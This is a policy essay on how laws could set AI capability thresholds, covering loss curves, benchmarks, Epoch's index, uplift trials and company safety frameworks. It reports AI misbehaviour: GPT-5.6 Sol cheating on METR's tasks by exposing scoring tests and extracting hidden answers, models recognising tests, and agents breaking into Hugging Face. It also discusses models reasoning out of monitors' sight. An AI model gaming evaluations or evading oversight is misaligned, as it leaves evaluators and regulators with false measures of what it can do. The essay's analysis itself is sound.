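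Microsoft is unusually close to OpenAI, owning shares in the company and holding a licence to its technology until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). For Anthropic to do the same, OpenAI would have to show a direct rival its code, or Anthropic would have to let OpenAI run an unreleased model. A regulator could instead test every company's base models on a secret collection of texts, but it would need access to the models in a form that companies never sell.

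The Microsoft model also shows how using loss avoids some arguments over compute. Exame reports that Microsoft pretrained what appears to be the same model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. At about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, that is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the American limit. If Microsoft used a less precise number format that runs twice as fast, the total would be about 10²⁶ FLOP, but the model's loss would still be 0.819.

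### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased internal models. The latest of these, from November, had a much lower loss than its predecessors, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

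Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. The most important is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's in-house capability index, and IT之家 reports the figures. The table applies two invented limits to those figures.

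| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Limit: loss no lower than 0.88 | Limit: index no higher than 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

A loss limit of 0.88 stops GPT-4.5 and allows o3, although o3 is 12 points higher on the index. An index limit of 140 stops o3 and allows GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their index scores rise from 130 to 133 and then 140.

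A limit on pretraining loss could miss advances in capability for years. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. If the industry had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, the agreement would have held back GPT-4.5 but not OpenAI's reasoning models.

Pachocki had already conceded this weakness, writing that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity, and he proposed using other measurements as well. But he and Kaplan disagree about how much pretraining matters relative to later training. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities and later training mostly brings them out. If he is right, a limit on pretraining loss also restricts what reinforcement learning can eventually achieve, even if nobody sees the full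 result at first.

The figures for GPT-4o and o3 are compatible with both the view that reinforcement learning drew out abilities GPT-4o's base model already had and the view that it created new ones. The effect on a legal limit is much the same either way. A regulator who tested GPT-4o and concluded that models with a loss of 0.904 were safe would have been judging a model 22 points below o3. The limit might eventually restrain progress, but the regulator could not have known how capable a model would become before that happened.

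Kaplan also thinks a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring systems in which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's automated tests give his worry some support, because the larger pretrained models had lower misalignment scores. IT之家 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The differences are small, and Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which could make their behaviour look better than it is.

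His third objection is that companies could make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening the model.

Kaplan wants developers to track general capability after all the training, rather than loss, along with how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also add outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. But he agrees with Pachocki on one reason to watch pretraining, which is that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

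### What each company stands to gain

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the losses lets competitors see how OpenAI is doing, which is a real disadvantage. But OpenAI also benefits if every rival accepts the same limit, because it could then slow down without falling behind. Since outsiders can't compare the heights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves, they can't tell which company a common limit would stop first.

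Anthropic's preferred measures suit it in some ways. Kaplan's argument uses an index that Anthropic calculates itself, and the company has already adopted a version of the delay he recommends. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic had also listed on the stock market on 19 November. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company can check the delays it announces.

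But Kaplan's argument about reinforcement learning is awkward for Anthropic, which uses reinforcement learning heavily and admits that some of its training environments were faulty. His main evidence about loss also comes from OpenAI's figures. Even someone who distrusted Anthropic's index could check that o3 scores higher than GPT-4.5 on many public tests.

### A benchmark score as a legal limit

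A benchmark measures the finished model, so its score reflects whatever reinforcement learning has added. A judge can also compare the score with a limit. But the score depends on how the tester ran it.

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and carries out its moves. The score was 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed to help the model manage what it remembered from earlier moves.

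If a law restricted models that scored above 80%, Astra would be exempt on the first result and restricted on the second. The legislature could name a harness in the statute, but the right choice depends on what it wants to measure. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize treats its result as the like-for-like figure. If the legislature wants to know what people could do with the model, the higher score is more relevant, because anyone trying to misuse Astra can give it better software. A company facing a legal limit would argue for the harness that gave the lower score.

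Benchmark tasks may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects and checks each solution by running tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved all 500 problems would score no more than about 84%, and a law with a 90% threshold would not cover it. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score might partly reflect memorization.

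Benchmarks also become too easy very quickly. The leading model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026, and Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness less than six months later. A limit of 10% might have seemed distant when legislators began drafting, but it might have covered several models before they voted. Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, legislators can't just apply the old limit to a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the replacement aren't comparable, and that performance on one benchmark is a weak guide to performance on another.

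Its example is that by 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Part of the reason, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, is that most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with clear answers, while people's work often involves other people and goals that change along the way. Making a weapon is more like that kind of work than like a benchmark task.

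### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids dependence on any one test by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. In its original form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Both D and α belong to the particular benchmark. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. If one model gets half marks on an easy benchmark and another gets half marks on a hard one, the formula can rank them even though they took different tests. When the easy benchmark fills up, Epoch can add a harder one and keep the same scale.

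This largely solves the problem of saturated tests and reduces the effect of a faulty benchmark or an unusual harness. But the resulting estimate has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.55, with a range from 156.10 to 161.24, and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.71, with a range from 158.95 to 164.88. A limit of 160 falls inside both ranges. A court that used the central estimates would find GPT-5.4 Pro legal and GPT-5.5 Pro illegal, but the data don't clearly show which side of the limit either model is on.

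A court could treat a model as over the limit only if the whole range was above 160. That would protect developers from statistical noise but reward a company whose models had been tested little, since less data means a wider range. If the law applied as soon as any part of the range exceeded 160, developers would have a reason to have their models tested more.

The method can also change. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), Epoch describes a new statistical model that gives better estimates of uncertainty. This is a sensible improvement for researchers, but if a law relied on the index, it could alter a company's duties when the company's models hadn't changed. Anthropic also uses an internal version of the index, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes from Epoch's public one. A statute would therefore have to specify whose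 version of the index it uses and which edition.

A study of prices suggests that such scales rank models more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a quality scale from benchmark results to estimate how fast AI services were getting cheaper at constant quality. Removing benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking (its correlation with the original was 0.998). But it moved the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, compared with a main estimate of 0.73, because the gaps between models had changed. A legal limit at 160 depends on those gaps, while a law covering the ten highest-ranked models would depend mainly on their order.

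A good measure of general ability would still be only a partial guide to danger. Scores on different benchmarks rise together closely enough for one number to predict many of them. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in Notes from the Circus, therefore goes too far as an objection to the index when it denies that intelligence comes in amounts at all. But a single number hides differences in specific abilities. Two models could both score 150, one excellent at mathematics and mediocre at biology and the other the reverse, and a regulator worried about pathogens would care mainly about the second.

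General ability probably matters more for some dangers than others. Someone with no training who wants guidance through a long laboratory project needs a system that can understand vague questions, diagnose mistakes and read scientific papers. A low score on a broad index is therefore some reassurance about a chatbot, but not about a narrow biological model. A high score is only a reason to examine the system more closely.

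### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI. A company could be covered, for example, if it spent $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that limits on individual models are fragile because developers change their methods, and that many of the risks depend on how a company works, such as how it protects its secrets or uses models internally before release.

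A limit based on research spending would avoid several of the problems with compute. If Anthropic were over the limit, the law could cover all its models, including any version of Opus that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It would no longer matter whether a distilled model counts as new. The law could also require precautions during internal tests, such as those in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, regardless of how much compute was used to train the models. Accountants already audit research spending, although a company such as Google would have to separate its AI research from the rest.

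Research spending is a better trigger than revenue. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. That year, it reportedly had about $28 million in revenue and lost about $540 million. A revenue threshold of $500 million, like California's, would have exempted the company with the strongest language model in the world. The same threshold would cover a supermarket chain with billions in revenue, even if it used AI only to forecast demand. California excludes the supermarket by also requiring a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but that brings back the difficulties of counting compute.

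The California policy report by Bommasani and colleagues judged thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees, to be mostly undesirable for AI at present. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is less open to this criticism than headcount because it counts only spending on AI. The report found training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but recommended combining it with others for most purposes.

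A spending threshold still becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. At the price of $1.40 an hour used earlier, a company with an annual AI budget of $900 million could spend a third of it on one training run and reach about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the American limit, while remaining exempt. A university group with a dangerous biological model would fall much further below the threshold. A company-based law therefore works best for risks from the few organisations at the frontier and needs a separate rule for small groups with specialised models.

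Company size also gives no reason to think a particular model is dangerous. A large budget is a reason to inspect a company's security or require it to test its models, but it would make no sense to ban a weak translation program because its developer spent $2 billion on other things. Money can still be used to define capability. According to Notes from the Circus, which cites documents reported by The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to treat artificial general intelligence as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profits. Two companies can use that number to settle a dispute, but a model's profits depend on what customers will pay, and a system that helped people make weapons might earn nothing.

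### Limits relative to the leaders

A law can keep pace with AI by covering whichever models are close to the best ones. The EU already defines high-impact capabilities this way, although it presumes a model has them if its training compute exceeds a fixed amount. A law could, for example, cover every model that scores within five points of the leader on Epoch's index.

But a limit set relative to the top score could soon exempt a dangerous model, as could one set relative to the largest training run. GPT-5 topped Epoch's list with a score of 150 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07 that December, which would have put GPT-5 outside the five-point range after four months. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as a high biological risk, and it was no less able to help a novice in December than in August.

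Developers would also lose some of the advance notice that makes fixed rules attractive. A company planning a model would have to guess how good its competitors' models would be when it finished. It might not be able to find out afterwards either, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models. If the law counted only public models, the leading developers could affect everyone's duties by delaying a release.

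A relative limit can work as a trigger for tests, but it makes little sense as a ban. If a government banned models within five points of the leader and companies withdrew them, a weaker model would become the leader, and the ban would then cover it and its nearest rivals. If this kept happening, the rule would eventually remove every model from the market, even if no one had found a dangerous one.

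On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", The Business Times reports. People's abilities change slowly, so such a limit would not move each time a company released a model. But AI systems are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a legislature would have to choose which tasks and which people to compare. A model that beats an average adult at planning laboratory work may still be much worse than a trained virologist. The weapons risk, however, depends on what the adult can do with the model's help.

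## What can scientific evaluation establish, and what does it leave in dispute?

To find out whether a model would help an untrained person make a weapon, evaluators have to watch people try with and without it. They can measure how much further people get with the model, but someone must still decide how much help is too much. The measurements are also often too uncertain to show whether a model has passed that limit.

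### An evaluation from start to finish

*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on how regulators could use evaluations, describes the usual procedure. Evaluators first work out how a model could cause harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. They then design harmless tasks that stand in for the harmful ones and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the model.

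Evaluators begin with the route to harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide a biological attack into six stages: planning it, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, releasing it and avoiding detection. The attacker has to complete them all, so the chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆,

where each p is the chance of completing a stage after completing the ones before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances are 80%, 30%, 50%, 10%, 10% and 50%. The attack then succeeds 0.06% of the time. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 0.075%, because planning was never the main obstacle. A model that raised one of the 10% stages to 30% would triple it.

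Biosecurity experts have to estimate these probabilities with almost no real attacks to check them against. They also have to judge whether an attacker has alternatives. If there were two independent ways to acquire the materials, each with a 30% chance of working, that stage would succeed 51% of the time and the whole attack about 0.10%.

The next step is to apply a capability threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers models that give novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, CB-1, covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. To apply either threshold, someone has to decide how much help is meaningful or significant. The evaluators of the imagined model might require a doubling of the share of novices who succeed, but no biological fact makes that the right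 cutoff.

Measured uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. A search engine in 2026 is probably at least as useful as the tools of 2021, so a model will tend to show less uplift against today's internet than against OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

Evaluation tasks have to resemble the dangerous work without being dangerous, and evaluators must judge how closely they do. Written questions are quick to administer but don't test the manual skill that laboratory work requires. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, human experts score about 22%, and Anterola and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 at about 35%. Answering these questions is not the hard part of making a virus, so the model's higher score is not in itself alarming.

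Evaluators then try to elicit the model's best performance. They usually switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, to learn what it can do if those safeguards fail. They also have to decide how skilled a user to assume. A specialist in prompting may get correct instructions from a model that gives a novice confused ones, and the novice might later obtain software that a specialist has built. When evaluators stop without finding a capability, they assume their failure is good evidence about what others could achieve.

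Finally, the evaluators compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, and judge whether the difference crosses the threshold. If 12% succeed with the model and 6% without it, the uplift is twofold. But with 50 people in each group, that is six successes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This procedure works better for assessing misuse than for assessing some other dangers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators may find it much harder to assess whether a system will pursue harmful goals of its own. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the results of any evaluation less certain.

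### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes an experiment close to the imagined one, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

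In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a harmless virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The laboratory was fully equipped, but staff gave no technical instruction, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

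The study mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models more than doubling it.

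Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Far fewer did, so they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if models had doubled the odds of success.

The results for separate tasks were more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The model group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

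To use more of this information, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, though they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

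The transcripts help explain why the models' high scores on biology tests brought so little practical benefit. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used the models more did no better at the cell task, but more skilled users might have done better.

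### What a regulator could conclude

A regulator could reasonably conclude that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It could also conclude that an average uplift of more than about 2.6 per task was unlikely, but not that the models gave no help.

The legal result would depend on the threshold and the burden of proof. Suppose a statute restricts models that at least double a novice's success on such tasks. Because the interval includes two, the government couldn't prove that the model crosses the threshold, and the developer couldn't prove that it stays below, so whichever of them had the burden of proof would lose. With a threshold of three, the developer would win either way, because the whole interval is below three. Experts can calculate the interval, but the legislature has to choose the threshold and the burden of proof.

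The regulator would also have to consider what the trial left out. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the steps into a single project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But a real attacker might have longer than eight weeks and better software. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

By the time the trial's results came out in February 2026, the models it tested were out of date. Participants had mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Anthropic had since released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In April, GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial can't show how much the improvement in newer models would help a novice. A regulator deciding about a new model would have to extrapolate from the trial, which takes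 more judgement than reading the results of a trial of that model.

### Eleven hours or 270

Expert evaluators can disagree with each other, and even a single team can produce several answers for one model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

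GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate answers to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
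|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, and the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust.

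There are arguments for each method. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense because someone who asks a model to build a program and gets a stolen answer doesn't have a program that works on other problems. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and a failure mark hides that ability. Leaving these attempts out avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several of its longest and most informative tasks. Breaking into a scoring system is also a skill, and it matters to anyone worried about hacking.

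If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but restricted under both alternatives. The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, whereas the two calculations of training compute for Llama 3.1 405B differed by only 16%. Disputes over measurement would therefore probably be much smaller under a compute limit, though compute is a less direct measure of danger.

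METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which gave it no reason to think the model was far ahead of its rivals. So experts can rule out an extreme capability without agreeing on a precise measurement. METR's conclusion would be easier to contest in court than a number, since it rests partly on a trend that the next model might break.

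### Deciding before the evidence is clear

Developers have to choose safeguards before they have good evidence, so they often treat a model as dangerous when they can't show that it isn't. OpenAI did this with GPT-5. It also treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, as "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). None of the three reaches "High" for self-improvement.

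A "High" rating is therefore a decision about safeguards, and may not be a finding that the model has the capability. Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 crossed CB-1 was provisional in the same way, and the company has kept it for later models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for weapons uplift. These ratings don't show whether Google's model was less dangerous than the other two companies' models or Google demanded more evidence.

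Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own uplift trials, people's scores on laboratory protocols rose by a factor of 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. The second figure was just short of the twofold increase that Anthropic had chosen beforehand as a signal. Experts then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences between the models could be noise. If a law had banned models that reached a twofold increase, chance might have decided whether Opus 4.5 was legal.

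Anthropic has a higher threshold, CB-2, for models that significantly help skilled, moderately resourced groups cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. It found that Opus 4.7 did not cross this threshold, but said that many existing models already give such groups "significant help" if the phrase is read literally. Anthropic considers that reading too literal for the risk it has in mind and will probably revise the wording. A company can interpret its own policy according to the policy's purpose, but if a legislature copied the same wording into a statute, a judge might hold developers to its literal meaning.

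Such caution imposes little burden if it leads only to extra monitoring or a filter on questions about pathogens. But if a precautionary rating meant a ban, nobody could release a model until someone had proved that it lacked a capability. A trial as large as the one in Boston could not have provided that proof, because it could not have ruled out a twofold uplift.

### How companies write their thresholds

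Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and eight set out conditions for halting development. Earlier that year, the Frontier Model Forum called such thresholds a compromise between measuring compute and estimating risk.

That month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

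The policies did especially poorly on quantitative thresholds, for which eight of the twelve scored 10% or less. They typically used terms like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift was meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement was an exception, which refers to a model that brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. No company stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state how likely such harm would have to be before the company stopped.

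Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their written policies, so a company with good practices but a vague policy would score badly. The scoring also involved judgement, and aviation may be an unfair comparison for such a young industry. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the low scores are only partly due to the state of the science.

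The vagueness has legal consequences in California, where SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If a framework promises safeguards once a model provides "meaningful uplift", the developer can argue that an uplift of 1.97 was not meaningful. A promise to add safeguards at 1.5 would be much easier to enforce, so companies have a reason to avoid being that specific.

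Putting a number in the policy would also expose a choice that companies now make implicitly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) observes that capability thresholds contain hidden assumptions about how much risk is tolerable. A company that waits for a twofold uplift before acting has accepted the risk from a model that makes success 1.9 times as likely, even if no one has estimated how many deaths that implies.

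### Thresholds from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose making these choices explicit with minimum thresholds for all companies. For misuse, they would start from expected harm:

expected annual harm = N × P × H,

where N is the number of attempted attacks each year, P the chance that each succeeds and H the average harm from a success. The relevant figure is the difference that AI makes. With invented numbers, 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $10 million of damage each time give $200 million. If a public model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $450 million, so the model has added $250 million. If the developer can cut that added harm by 90% by offering the model only to vetted customers, it falls to $25 million. The same model could then be above a limit in one form of release and below it in another.

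The method works best for hacking, because researchers can draw on surveys of victims, records of past breaches and realistic tests. Anterola and colleagues put worldwide harm from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their figures for how much AI adds to this are illustrative guesses, so they base their lowest threshold on a test instead, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A model would cross the threshold if, with a fixed amount of computation and fixed software, it completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. No model from before 2026 had completed it.

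A regulator could run this test today, but the proposed statistical rule has a flaw. A model crosses the line when the lower end of a particular type of confidence interval is above zero, which happens whenever the model succeeds even once. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. Which models crossed the line would therefore depend heavily on the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues want that number fixed in advance, but a legislature would still have to choose it. A run of failures is also weak reassurance. Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 15 of its attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%.

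One proposed threshold for AI that automates AI research is progress at least five times faster than a company's past trend for at least three months, measured on an index such as Epoch's. If the past trend were 10 points a year, a company would reach the threshold by gaining 12.5 points in three months. OpenAI's best score rose by only about five points in the four months after GPT-5. METR has already estimated a doubling in the speed of progress for recent models, but a doubling would be well short of the threshold. The threshold is high because it is meant to be a minimum that all three leading companies have in effect accepted, and companies could still adopt stricter ones.

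Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biology. They found no test that covers the whole route to harm, leaves room for models to improve, and has been checked across companies. They also found no expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, especially the physical stages that stop most people. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is close to zero and nobody has observed P. Evidence can show next year that an expert misjudged the cost of ransomware, but there may never be any evidence to check an estimate of a novice's chance of preparing a pathogen for release.

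Under the proposed threshold, experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, with ranges, and a computer would simulate the whole attack many times. An AI model would exceed the threshold if its uplift at the 90th percentile of those simulations were above a value set in advance, such as two, and if most of the help came at the difficult physical stages. A legislature could write this rule now, but officials would have no reliable inputs for it.

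### Are there any criteria a government could adopt?

A legislator might fairly complain that after years of work, evaluators still can't say which test results should allow a company to release a model. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed how to determine that a threshold has been crossed as an open question. More than a year later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reported that experts had not agreed on the best way to model AI risk. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods for risk modeling but doesn't define them. Legislators could already write a compute limit into a bill, although it is a crude measure.

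Part of the answer is that people who make this complaint are asking scientists for a political decision. Legislators have to decide how much risk to allow, as they do with the blood-alcohol limit, and evaluators can't tell them whether to tolerate a 1.4-fold or a twofold uplift. If legislators chose a figure and a burden of proof, evaluators would know how large a trial they needed.

Concrete proposals also exist for hacking and automated research. They are imperfect, but the EU and California also legislated with an imperfect measure of compute. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. For example, if a twofold uplift were intolerable, a law could require safeguards once uplift reaches 1.5 times. The margin protects against measurement errors, but it also means the law covers more harmless models.

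This reply is weakest for biology, the danger legislators mention most. Setting a numerical threshold would not make up for missing evidence about the physical stages of an attack. For now, evaluators can give a government reasons to require safeguards or further tests for a model, but they can't identify a score on biological tests below which the model would be safe to release.

### Time, access and skill

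Better evidence would be expensive because it would require a much larger trial. The novices in Hong and colleagues' Boston trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory between them, but had too few successes to settle its main question. By a standard formula, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had. The researchers also needed a secure laboratory, ethical approval, and biosecurity advisers who could judge whether it was safe to publish. One of the trial's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI developers. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

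Evaluators need access and information that developers don't give ordinary customers. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to questions about the company's own findings. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

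Governments can build some of this expertise themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has assembled one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A smaller country might struggle to hire even a few people who understand both language models and virology, and AI companies also want to hire them.

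Money and staff would not remove the delay. Nearly eight months passed between the first session in Boston and publication, and a law that required such a trial before every release would delay each model by about that long. Written tests are much faster, but Opus 4 had already beaten human experts on one before the Boston trial showed that this skill gave novices little help.

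## How are legal numbers gamed when the thing measured is disputed?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about attempts to control the money supply, observed that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control purposes. This observation, known as Goodhart's law, applies to training compute once a law gives developers a reason to lower the figure.

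### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four failures that people often treat as one. Of these, only adversarial failure requires someone to work against the regulator.

Regressional failure happens because choosing by a proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. Suppose a regulator can evaluate only five models and picks the five with the most training compute. Some will be on the list because their developers trained them inefficiently, so on average the five are less dangerous than their compute suggests. In a simple model where the measure equals danger plus random noise, and danger and noise are normally distributed and vary equally, a model four points above average on the measure will typically be two points above average in danger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest failure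 to beat, because a regulator who knows how noisy the measure is can adjust for it. The adjustment corrects the average but doesn't show which of the five models are harmless.

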